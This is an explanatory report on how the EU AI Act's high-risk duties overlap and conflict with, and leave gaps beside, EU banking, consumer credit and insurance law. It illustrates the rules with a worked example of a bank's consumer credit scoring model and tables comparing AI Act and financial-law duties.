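# Overlaps, conflicts and gaps between AI law and financial regulation

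## What are horizontal and sectoral rules for AI in finance?

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union are subject to two kinds of law when they use artificial intelligence (AI). Horizontal rules apply to a technology or an activity in every industry. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), for example, binds hospitals, employers and police forces as well as lenders. Sectoral rules, such as bank capital law and insurance law, apply to a single industry. Most sectoral rules are older than the AI Act and were not written with AI in mind, but they already cover many of the same subjects, such as how a firm builds a statistical model, who checks it and what happens when it fails.

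A fictional but ordinary example is a mid-sized Spanish bank that lends to households online. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks use some kind of AI. That figure includes chatbots and fraud filters, so the share that uses machine learning to score borrowers is presumably lower.

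An applicant asks a bank for €10,000 to buy a car. A machine-learning model trained on earlier borrowers' repayment records estimates the probability that she will default within a year. The bank's lending software uses this estimate to accept or refuse her and to set her interest rate, and its risk department uses it to calculate how much capital the bank must hold against the loan.

At least six EU laws apply to this model. The AI Act applies because the model scores a person for credit. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) and the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) apply because the model's output helps set the bank's capital requirements. The second Consumer Credit Directive (CCD2) governs the decision on the applicant, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the cloud service the model runs on. The General Data Protection Regulation, a horizontal rule, covers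 the applicant's personal data. If the bank's insurance arm sells the applicant life cover for the loan, the insurance directive Solvency II also applies.

### The AI Act treats software as a product

The EU has long regulated the safety of toys, lifts and machines by requiring the maker to check the product against legal requirements before sale and put the CE mark on it. The maker answers to a national authority, which can order the product off the market. The AI Act applies this method to software. Article 1 lists the Act's aims as a better internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The maker of a strictly regulated system must analyse its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights,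 but this duty does not cover the risk that the firm using the system loses money.

The Act's requirements depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The third carries transparency duties, so a bank's chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. The same algorithm can therefore be high-risk when it scores loan applicants and face almost no new duties when it forecasts how much cash branches will need.

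Most duties fall on the provider or the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The Spanish bank built its scoring model in-house, so it is both. If it had bought the model, the seller would normally be the provider.

Before the model scores real applicants, the bank, as provider, must set up a risk management system, check that the training data represent the people the model will score, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and test the model against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must also design the system so that staff can overrule a score or stop it. The bank then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets all these requirements.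 For credit scoring, it does this itself, with no outside assessor. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the model in an EU database.

After launch, the bank must keep the documentation for ten years and correct or withdraw the model if it does not meet the requirements. The bank answers to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act for that kind of system. As deployer, the bank must also follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the model, and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

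Banks had compliance departments and model controls long before the AI Act, which treats some of its duties as met when a firm meets similar duties in financial law. This is called deemed compliance. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that follows the governance rules in financial law meets most of its duty to run a quality management system. The exceptions are risk management for the AI system, monitoring after launch, and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26(5), a financial institution that deploys an AI system can also meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. Deemed compliance does not extend to documentation and logs, which the bank must still produce but keeps with its other regulatory records.

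A 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where EU law on products such as toys and lifts already gives equal protection. This power does not cover financial law.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act's duties start on different dates. Two of the dates below are new because the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation (2026/1744), postponed the high-risk duties a few days before the first of them would have applied.

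| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to makers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can serve many tasks and sit inside many systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply, including disclosure by chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses such as credit scoring (before the change: 2 August 2026) |
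| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI inside regulated products such as lifts (before the change: 2 August 2027) |

According to the recitals, the duties were postponed because standards were late and some member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The standards matter because the Act is deliberately vague. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. A harmonised standard would turn that phrase into something a bank can test, and a firm that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. The law firm Cooley points out that, under the old timetable, firms would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify.

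None of this suspended the financial rules, and supervisors went on applying them to the same models.

### Financial law starts from the firm

The CRR and CRD aim to ensure that banks can survive their own bad loans. The CRR sets how much capital a bank needs, meaning the money, mostly shareholders', that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The CRD, which each member state writes into national law, covers licences, internal governance and the powers of the prudential supervisor, the authority that checks whether a firm is sound. For the largest euro-area banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB).

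Each loan gets a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of the weighted total. Under the standard approach, an ordinary consumer loan has a weight of 75%, so the applicant's €10,000 loan counts as €7,500 and requires €600 of capital. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank may instead use an internal model to calculate the weight from its own estimates of default. A model that underestimates borrowers' risk leaves the bank with too little capital. Supervisors must therefore approve the approach before a bank uses it and approve material changes before the bank makes them, as the EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) explains (RTS are regulatory technical standards, the detailed rules beneath a law). Another CRR provision, *Article 174 Use of models* (2020), requires that a statistical model for sorting borrowers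 have good predictive power and not distort capital requirements.

Banks have built a wider practice around these approvals, called model risk management. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, assigns people who did not build a model to validate it, and compares forecasts with what borrowers later did. The EU has no single statute on model risk management. The expectations come from the CRR, the CRD and supervisors' guidance, and they are most demanding for models used to set capital requirements.

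The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (CCD2) protects borrowers, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A lender must use relevant and accurate information on an applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances to judge whether she can repay; social networks do not count as a source, according to the European Parliament's summary. If the lender processes her data automatically, she can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, under Article 18(8) as the legal database Lawplayer reproduces it. Under Article 18(7), a lender that assessed an applicant wrongly cannot later cancel her loan for that reason unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

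Solvency II sets capital and risk management rules for insurers, much as the CRR and CRD do for banks, so that policyholders get paid. Since 2016, insurers have had to hold enough capital to survive a year of losses so bad that it should come only once in 200 years. An insurer may calculate the amount with its own model if the supervisor approves. Its risk management must also cover underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and on what terms. This would include using a model to price life cover based on an applicant's health.

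Under the outsourcing rules, a financial firm that hands a task to a supplier stays responsible for it. DORA applies this principle to technology in detail. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms to manage technology risks, report major incidents to their supervisors, test whether their systems withstand failures and attacks, and include certain clauses in supplier contracts. EU authorities can also directly oversee a supplier on which much of the sector depends, by designating it a critical third-party provider. DORA aims to keep services such as payments and lending running when, for example, a data centre fails, while other laws cover whether credit scores are fair.

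The difference in aims has practical effects. If the Spanish bank's model wrongly refuses most applicants from one poor district, the bank forgoes some interest and its solvency hardly changes, but the error is a serious failure under the AI Act. If the model is instead too generous to all applicants alike, no group has much reason to complain, but the bank could fail.

### Duplication, conflict and gap

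Two rules duplicate each other when they require the same thing. For example, the AI Act and the capital rules both require a bank to document how it built its credit model.

A conflict exists where a firm cannot easily meet two rules together, or where the guidance on them is contradictory. The laws themselves may conflict, as they would if one statute ordered the bank to delete rejected applications after a year and another ordered it to keep them for ten. Probably more often, the laws are compatible but two supervisors interpret them differently. For example, postcodes may predict default well but also correlate with ethnicity. No law orders the bank to keep the postcode in its model or to drop it. But the prudential supervisor could object to the loss of accuracy if the bank removes it, while the market surveillance authority could object to the bias if it stays.

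In November 2025, the EBA compared the text of the AI Act with that of banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions that this does not mean the two frameworks fit together seamlessly, and that a bank in good standing with its prudential supervisor does not automatically comply with the AI Act. Lawmakers seem to share this concern, since a recital of the 2026 amendments calls on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

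A gap is a risk that no rule or no supervisor covers. For example, an AI assistant that summarises loan files for credit officers might count as preparatory under the AI Act, and it isn't used to calculate the bank's capital requirements. In that case, there may be nobody outside the bank who checks whether the summaries are right.

### How overlap can make lending less safe

People who complain about overlapping rules usually object to the cost, but slow approvals can also create risk. In March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EBA noted that the number of model changes classed as "material" had strained supervisors and hampered timely improvements. A bank waiting for approval keeps lending with a model it already wants to replace. These delays arose under the capital rules alone, so they don't show what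 effect the AI Act will have. From December 2027, though, a substantial change to a credit model could require a new conformity assessment as well as the supervisor's permission.

The AI Act gives the bank a second reason to leave old models alone. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system already in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank can keep its scoring model outside those duties for years by not redesigning it. Credit models become less accurate as borrowers' jobs, debts and habits change, but the rule makes an ageing model cheaper to run than a redesigned one.

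Duplication also takes time away from testing, because the few people who can test a credit model properly have to present the same evidence in two formats. Still, a single set of rules does not guarantee that firms do the work. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. The AI Act's data duties for credit scoring did not yet apply, so banks fell short under financial supervision alone. This supports a second law, at least on data quality, if banks respond to it by improving their data.

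## Which financial uses of AI does the AI Act cover, and which does it leave out?

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover few of the AI models used in finance. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has two entries about financial services. Point 5(b) covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Other entries may cover a bank's recruitment software, as they would any employer's.

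A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its use is on the list, however much harm the system could do. The Commission can add uses to the list by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the fullest attempt to settle disputes over what the two short entries cover. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems as high-risk, according to *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026). The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but they had not appeared by early December. The final version will not bind courts, but market surveillance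 authorities will probably use it as their starting point, so a bank that classifies a system differently will need to document good reasons.

Under the draft, whether a system is on the list depends on the provider's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, explains that authorities can infer that purpose from the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the advertising. Human involvement does not change the purpose, so the Spanish bank cannot take its scoring model off the list by having an employee sign every refusal.

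### Which credit models count

The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract. A credit score is any representation of this, such as a number, a rank or a label. A system that assesses creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk, even if it doesn't belong to the lender. This covers credit agencies that sell scores to banks or landlords but don't reject applicants themselves.

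Point 5(b) does not cover loans to companies. The Commission also leaves out systems that assess a company director personally when she guarantees her firm's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders count as natural persons, yet the Commission leaves out systems that score an unincorporated business using only business data. This distinction makes little difference to a baker who trades under her own name, since she usually owes the bakery's debts personally. But her bank's duties could depend on whether the model uses only the bakery's accounts or also her personal card payments.

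The Commission also reads point 5(b) as covering only essential credit. Point 5(b) does not say this, but the heading of point 5 refers to "essential" services. Ordinary loans, mortgages, credit card limits and overdrafts count as essential, while premium credit cards, travel loans and margin credit (money borrowed against securities) do not. A system used for both kinds of credit is high-risk, so a bank that scores all its consumers with one model is still covered. A lender that finances only holidays might avoid the high-risk classification, but it would have to show the authority that its system has no other purpose.

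Pricing systems are harder to classify. The Commission accepts that a credit score can directly influence a borrower's interest rate, but it leaves out a system that only sets prices, even if the system uses the score as an input. It does cover a system that scores and prices in one integrated process. The Commission also says in the draft that it treats several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so that firms cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system up. If a bank runs a scoring model and then a pricing model on the same application, it could cite the exclusion to argue that the pricing model is not covered, while its market surveillance authority could cite the rule on joint output to argue that it is.

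Suppose the pricing model charges people from the car loan applicant's district 9% instead of 7% for no good reason. On her €10,000 loan, she would pay about €570 too much over five years. If the pricing model is a separate system, the AI Act does not require anyone to test it for bias. CCD2 requires the lender to tell her that it used automated processing to personalise the offer, but she cannot judge from this whether the offer is fair.

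The entry also leaves out several other lending tools. The Commission's examples include software that values collateral, monitors borrowers for signs of default after the bank has lent, or handles complaints about refusals. A tool that helps applicants fill in the form is also outside the entry, even if it shows them how each answer might change their chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the assessment.

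### Fraud filters, money laundering and capital

The fraud exception applies only if the system's main purpose is to detect fraud. A typical example is a tool that spots forged payslips or altered identity cards. The exception holds even if the bank then uses the tool's output in its credit assessment. If the tool wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged, she may lose the loan just as she would with a bad credit score, but the bank does not have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems when using the tool. Lawmakers presumably did not want to slow down tools that also protect customers.

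Systems that raise money-laundering alerts normally fall outside point 5(b) because they don't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception for fraud detection does not apply to them, because the Commission does not treat money laundering as financial fraud, given that other EU laws govern it. If a bank links the alerts to its credit assessment, so that the system serves both purposes, the high-risk duties may apply.

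Recital 58, in the Act's preamble, also puts systems for calculating banks' and insurers' capital requirements outside the high-risk class. A recital helps interpret a law but cannot override its articles and annexes, and point 5(b) makes an exception only for fraud detection. The Commission therefore excludes a model used only to calculate capital but covers one that also scores applicants. This matters because capital law expects banks to use their internal models in lending decisions too.

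### Life and health insurance

Point 5(c) covers systems that assess a person's risk, set their premium, or do both, so pricing alone is enough in life and health insurance, unlike in lending. The Commission includes accident, sickness and long-term care insurance, and personal pensions where they significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. It also includes credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. If the Spanish bank's insurance arm uses AI to price the life cover on the car loan, that system is high-risk in its own right.

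This category has no fraud exception, so a pricing system with a fraud-detection feature remains high-risk. A separate fraud-detection tool falls outside the category, as do motor insurance, home insurance and insurance-based investment products.

The most surprising omission is probably claims handling. An insurer must meet the high-risk duties when it uses AI to decide whether to accept a 58-year-old with diabetes, but not when it uses AI two years later to decide whether her policy covers an operation. The Commission acknowledges that the outcome of a claim can affect how people benefit from their insurance, but it treats claims handling as a different activity from risk assessment and pricing. A wrongly rejected claim may harm the policyholder more than a high premium, and she would have to rely on insurance law and the courts.

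### The filter for minor tasks

Even a system with a listed purpose can leave the high-risk class, under Article 6(3), if it does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
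- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider makes this judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept it mandatory. A market surveillance authority can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

The filter is of little use for credit scoring, because a system that profiles people can never qualify for it. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their economic situation or reliability. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that many systems that assess creditworthiness do this.

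The filter is more useful for tools like the assistant that summarises loan files for credit officers. The Commission gives no example from lending, but it considers an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. That system passes the filter because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By analogy, the loan assistant should pass if the credit officer reads the file. It should fail if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", recommends a decision, or describes the applicant as unreliable.

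This relies heavily on the credit officer. If she has 60 files to clear by the evening and reads only the summaries, an omitted debt or a misread salary will directly affect the decision. The provider classifies the tool by its intended use, which may differ from how a busy office uses it.

### Is a logistic regression high-risk?

Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's machine learning. It gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An invented model with two facts might look like this:

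z = −3 + 2 × (share of income that goes on existing debts) + 0.8 × (1 if she lives in a listed postcode, otherwise 0)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who spends 30% of her income on debts and lives outside the listed postcodes has z = −2.4 and an estimated default risk of 8.3%. If she lives in a listed postcode, z rises to −1.6 and the risk to 16.8%. A bank that refuses applicants with an estimated risk above 10% would refuse her only if she lives in a listed postcode.

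Before asking whether a model is high-risk, a bank has to ask whether it is an AI system. The Act's definition depends on a system's ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. In guidance from July 2025, the Commission confirmed that the definition is not meant to cover simpler traditional statistical models, but Hogan Lovells notes that whether a model is covered still depends on the facts of each case. The guidance mentions linear and logistic regression in a passage about optimisation methods, which leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers a regression that predicts who will default.

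On 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) asked lawmakers to remove the doubt by excluding generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, from the Act's high-risk class when banks use them for credit scoring. It argued that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how such a model works, and that analysts can measure each parameter's influence with well-established tools. It said that lawmakers wrote the high-risk duties mainly for complex models whose workings are hard to see, and that applying them to regressions, which banking supervisors already examine, would add costs and do little to reduce risk.

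The ECB takes the same approach in its guide to internal models, which exempts generalised linear models from the stricter expectations it sets for complex models. The ECB limited its request to stand-alone regressions, so a regression inside a larger AI system would still need to be assessed as part of that system.

This argument doesn't address the Commission's reason for the listing. Credit scores often determine whether people get essential services, and the Commission's main concern is discrimination, which a simple model can produce as easily as a complex one. In the example above, anyone can read the weight of 0.8 on the postcode. But if most residents of the listed postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, the model may still refuse many of them because of how their neighbours repaid. The formula doesn't mention ethnicity, so finding the problem requires comparing refusal rates between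 groups.

Transparency helps once somebody looks for bias, because a bank can quickly remove or shrink the postcode weight. That is much harder with a model that combines hundreds of variables. Discrimination in consumer credit is illegal even without the AI Act, but a refused applicant sees only her own refusal and is unlikely to discover a pattern. The Act makes the lender check its data for bias before it scores anyone. The ECB's reasons are therefore strong arguments against extra duties to explain a regression but weak ones against the duty to test it for bias. The exclusion would have removed both duties for a type of model that the ECB itself calls broadly used.

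Lawmakers do not seem to have granted the request. The 2026 amendments cite the ECB's opinion in the preamble, but the recitals on classification deal with safety components in products and with registration under the filter. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists the main changes and does not mention an exclusion for regression. A bank with a regression scorecard can still argue that its model is too simple to be an AI system. If it relies on that argument and is wrong, it will have run a high-risk system without the required checks, so complying is the cautious choice.

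### Ten systems in one group

Suppose the Spanish bank belongs to a group that also sells insurance and investments. The table applies the Commission's draft to ten of the group's AI systems and lists the main financial rules for each. DORA covers the technology behind all ten, and the General Data Protection Regulation applies wherever a system uses personal data. The table also includes the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) on trading and investment advice, and the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) on selling insurance.

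| System | Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? | Main financial rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit score | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | CCD2; the CRR if the score feeds into capital |
| Small-company loan score | No, if it assesses companies or uses only business data | CRR and CRD; EBA guidelines on lending |
| Capital model | No, if the bank uses it only for capital | CRR, including supervisory approval |
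| Fraud filter for loan and payment data | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose | PSD2 for payments; the bank's general risk controls |
| Money-laundering alerts | No, unless linked to a credit assessment | Anti-money-laundering law |
| Trading algorithm | No | MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading |
| Robo-adviser (automated investment advice) | No | MiFID II duty to recommend suitable investments |
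| Customer chatbot | No, but customers must know it is a machine | Rules for the product it discusses |
| Motor insurance pricing | No | Solvency II and IDD |
| Health insurance pricing | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Solvency II and IDD |

Only consumer credit scoring and health insurance pricing are high-risk without any condition. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk duties, but that it did not extend to the disclosure duty for chatbots. Who checks the disclosure depends partly on who built the chatbot's underlying model.

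Financial law already covers some uses of AI that Annex III omits. MiFID II requires a firm that trades by algorithm to test its systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. When such an algorithm fails, the losses fall mainly on the firm and the market, and financial law was written to deal with losses of that kind. Robo-advisers are a less clear case, since they can lose a retired couple's savings. MiFID II requires the firm to ask clients about their finances, experience and goals, and to recommend only what suits them. It does not specifically require the firm to test whether the software gives worse advice to some groups than to others.

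The AI Act's omission of motor insurance is harder to justify. EU countries require drivers to insure their cars, so someone who cannot afford a premium cannot legally drive to work. Motor pricing models can use postcodes, as credit models can, and overcharging one district does not threaten the insurer's solvency.

In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU agency that coordinates insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI governance and risk management. It covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including those used for motor pricing. The opinion explains to national supervisors how to apply existing law, chiefly Solvency II, the IDD and DORA, when an insurer uses AI, and it creates no new duties.

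Under this approach, an insurer first assesses how much risk a system poses and then adopts controls in proportion. Like the AI Act, the approach covers data quality, record-keeping, fairness, explanation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The legal basis for fairness predates the AI Act, since the IDD already requires insurers to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests. A supervisor could therefore ask a motor insurer why customers in one district pay more, and whether anyone has checked the model for bias.

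EIOPA's method has an advantage over a list. It covers claims handling and home insurance without an amendment to Annex III, and it lets a small insurer with a simple tool do less than a large one that prices millions of policies automatically. But an opinion addressed to supervisors is weaker than a statute. A motor insurer needs no conformity assessment, CE marking or entry in the EU database, and a driver cannot sue the insurer for ignoring the opinion. Her protection depends on how closely her national supervisor chooses to examine the insurer.

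## How much of the AI Act repeats what financial law already requires?

Before a bank uses a credit model, its validators test it, the bank documents how it works, and its supervisor may approve it. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require testing, documentation and oversight for the same model. Whether the bank must repeat the work depends on the requirement.

### How the EBA compared the two sets of rules

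In November 2025 José Manuel Campa, then chair of the EBA, sent the Commission the results of a mapping exercise. The EBA had compared the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems with banking and payments law, including the CRD, the CRR, DORA, PSD2 and CCD2. It graded each comparison "fully aligned", "partially aligned", "complementary" or "not present".

The EBA graded only one comparison as fully aligned, meaning that the AI Act duty was "substantively identical" to one in financial law, according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025), an article by a regulatory news service. It was the applicant's right to an explanation, which CCD2 also provides. The EBA found nothing comparable in financial law in roughly a third of the comparisons, and most of the rest fell into the two middle grades. These counts are a poor measure of workload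 because they give keeping a log the same weight as testing a model for discrimination.

The EBA's main finding, that there are no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking rules, is also limited by its timing. In November 2025 there were no harmonised standards under the Act and no Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The EBA was therefore comparing detailed banking rules with duties that nobody had yet spelled out, and few rules could contradict a phrase as general as "appropriate level of accuracy".

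The mapping covers only credit scoring, so it does not help an insurer that prices health cover. The EBA wrote it to help the Commission draft its guidelines. It has no legal force, and a market surveillance authority can disagree with any of the grades. The EBA saw no need to write new guidelines or revise its existing ones. In a resolution four days later, the European Parliament similarly called existing financial law "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms now use it. It also warned that unclear overlaps could raise compliance costs and slow adoption.

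### What the AI Act does about each overlap

The EBA sorted the AI Act's duties into three groups: those that financial law replaces wholly or in part, those that a bank may merge with something it already does, and those for which the Act offers no relief even though financial law has similar requirements. The table uses these groups, but its content comes from the amended Act as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, because the annex to the EBA's letter gets some article numbers wrong. For example, it misnumbers data governance, which is Article 10.

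| Duty | Relief for a bank | What the bank must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Financial law replaces most of it: Article 17(4) | Manage AI risks, monitor after launch, have procedures for incidents |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Financial law replaces it: Article 26(5) | Warn the provider and the authority of risks, and suspend the system |
| Incident reports | Equivalent reporting duties replace most of them: Article 73(9) | Report breaches of fundamental rights law |
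| Explanation to the applicant | Other EU law replaces it where it gives the same right: Article 86(3) | Explain decisions that no other law covers |
| Risk management | The bank may merge it: Article 9(10) | Cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Technical documentation | The bank keeps it with its financial records: Article 18(3) | Write the whole file |
| Logs | The bank keeps them with its financial records: Articles 19(2) and 26(6) | Record events automatically, keep logs for at least six months |
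| Monitoring by the provider | The bank may merge it if protection is equivalent: Article 72(4) | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs |
| Fundamental rights assessment | The bank may reuse its data protection assessment: Article 27(4) | Assess harm to groups of people, notify the authority |
| Human oversight | None (Articles 14 and 26(2)) | Everything |
| Data governance | None (Article 10) | Everything |
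| Accuracy and cybersecurity | None from financial law (Article 15) | Everything |

### Duties that financial law replaces

Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must contain. The Act treats a bank as meeting ten of these requirements if it follows the governance rules in financial law. The ten include testing procedures, data management, record-keeping and a clear division of responsibility. One of them is a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment. The Act still counts this requirement as met, even though conformity assessment comes from product law and is not part of the governance rules for banks.

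The end of Article 17(4) requires a bank that relies on the waiver to take harmonised standards into account, so a detailed standard on quality management could bring back some of the work the waiver removes. The waiver also covers only procedures, so even if a bank's procedures for managing data are deemed adequate, the data must still meet Article 10.

The Act's Recital 158 extends this treatment beyond banks to insurers, insurance intermediaries and other financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance. A credit agency that sells scores to banks is probably not such an institution, so it would have to build all thirteen parts. That seems reasonable, because a bank's supervisor already inspects how the bank is run, while a credit agency may have no comparable inspector.

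Article 26(5) waives "the monitoring obligation" for banks that deploy a system. The same paragraph also requires deployers to warn the provider and the authority when a system presents a risk, and to stop using it. A bank might argue that the waiver covers these duties too, but the narrower reading in the table is safer. The governance rules for banks are meant to keep the bank sound, and they don't require it to stop using a profitable model to protect the people the model refuses.

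The right to an explanation is the clearest case of two laws requiring the same thing, and the only pair of duties that the European Banking Authority found identical. The AI Act removes the duplication, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the right. An applicant for a car loan therefore uses the revised Consumer Credit Directive (CCD2). The duties overlap only for some loans, however, because CCD2 does not cover loans secured on a home. The Mortgage Credit Directive covers those loans and requires a lender to tell a refused applicant if the decision was automated, but it does not give her a right to hear the reasons. For that she would need Article 86, or the General Data Protection Regulation if no human took part in the decision.

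### Merging saves meetings more than work

Under Article 9(10), a bank may include the AI Act's risk management in its existing procedures, so one committee can review the model once, using one risk register. The register still has to cover more. Suppose the scoring model overestimates the risk of lending to people with irregular incomes, such as waiters and freelancers. The bank would record this as lost business under banking law and as people wrongly refused loans under the AI Act. The committee has to address the wrongful refusals even if the lost business is trivial.

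The documentation rules are similar. A company that puts AI into a lift may draw up a single set of technical documentation for the AI Act and the lift rules. The Act doesn't say the same for banks, but it lets them keep the AI documentation with their other records. A bank may still write one document for the AI Act and financial law if it contains everything on the AI Act's list, including foreseeable sources of discrimination. The Spanish bank must also write instructions for use, even though it built the model for itself. Because it is both provider and deployer, it must describe what the model can and cannot do and then follow its own instructions.

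Banks may merge the provider's monitoring into their existing system only if that system gives an equivalent level of protection. They will get little help in judging this before the deadline. The 2026 amendments dropped the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, which had been due in February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the credit scoring duties apply. In the recitals to those amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU also call for guidelines by 1 August 2027 on merging risk and quality management with existing systems, but these are for makers of regulated products such as lifts, not for banks.

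The fundamental rights assessment is in this group for a different reason. A bank may reuse parts of the assessment it carries out under data protection law, but Article 27 does not mention financial law.

### Data governance, line by line

The AI Act and financial law are most similarly worded on data governance, and the Act gives financial firms no relief from its requirements there. Article 10 of the AI Act has two counterparts in financial regulation. Article 174 of the CRR applies to statistical models that banks use to calculate capital under the IRB approach, and the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring cover automated models for credit decisions.

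| Subject | AI Act, Article 10 | CRR, Article 174 | EBA loan guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the data must represent | The people on whom the bank will use the system, in their own area and circumstances | The bank's actual borrowers | No specific rule for training data |
| Errors and missing data | As few as possible, given the purpose | A process for checking accuracy, completeness and appropriateness | Policies to ensure the quality of the input data |
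| Bias | Examine and reduce biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | No material biases | Policies to detect and prevent bias |
| Origin of the data | How the bank collected them and, for personal data, the original purpose | No specific rule | Inputs that the bank can trace and audit |

A bank might be wrong to conclude from the first three rows that it has already done all this. In an invented example, a bank tests a model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 5% defaulted. The 1,000 borrowers who live in a poor district defaulted at the same 5% rate as the rest. The model predicts a default rate of 9.5% for the district and 4.5% for the other 9,000 borrowers. That makes 95 plus 405 predicted defaults, or 500 in total, which matches the number that occurred.

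This model poses little risk to the bank's solvency. The total is right, the error in the district is on the cautious side, and the error elsewhere is half a percentage point. A careful validator who compares predictions with outcomes at each level of risk should notice that the high scores are too high. But correcting them would hardly be urgent, because the CRR mentions "material biases" next to a requirement that the model must not distort capital. The AI Act is meant to protect the person who lives in the district. If the bank refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 8%, she gets no loan, although people like her repay as reliably as other borrowers.

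Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires the data behind a bank's model to represent its actual borrowers. The AI Act requires the data to represent the people on whom the bank uses the system, which includes everyone who applies. If a bank rejects all applicants from a district, after a year it has no new borrowers there. Data that represent only its borrowers then gradually lose the people the model wrongly rejected, along with the evidence of the mistake.

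The loan guidelines come closer to the AI Act than the CRR does, because they deal with bias in credit decisions. A bank that followed them conscientiously would probably already compare refusal rates between groups. But they are guidelines, and they leave the bank to decide what counts as bias and how thoroughly to check for it.

The overlap is even more limited for smaller banks. A bank that calculates its capital under the standard approach does not have to follow Article 174, so the AI Act's data duties add more for it than for a large bank with approved internal models.

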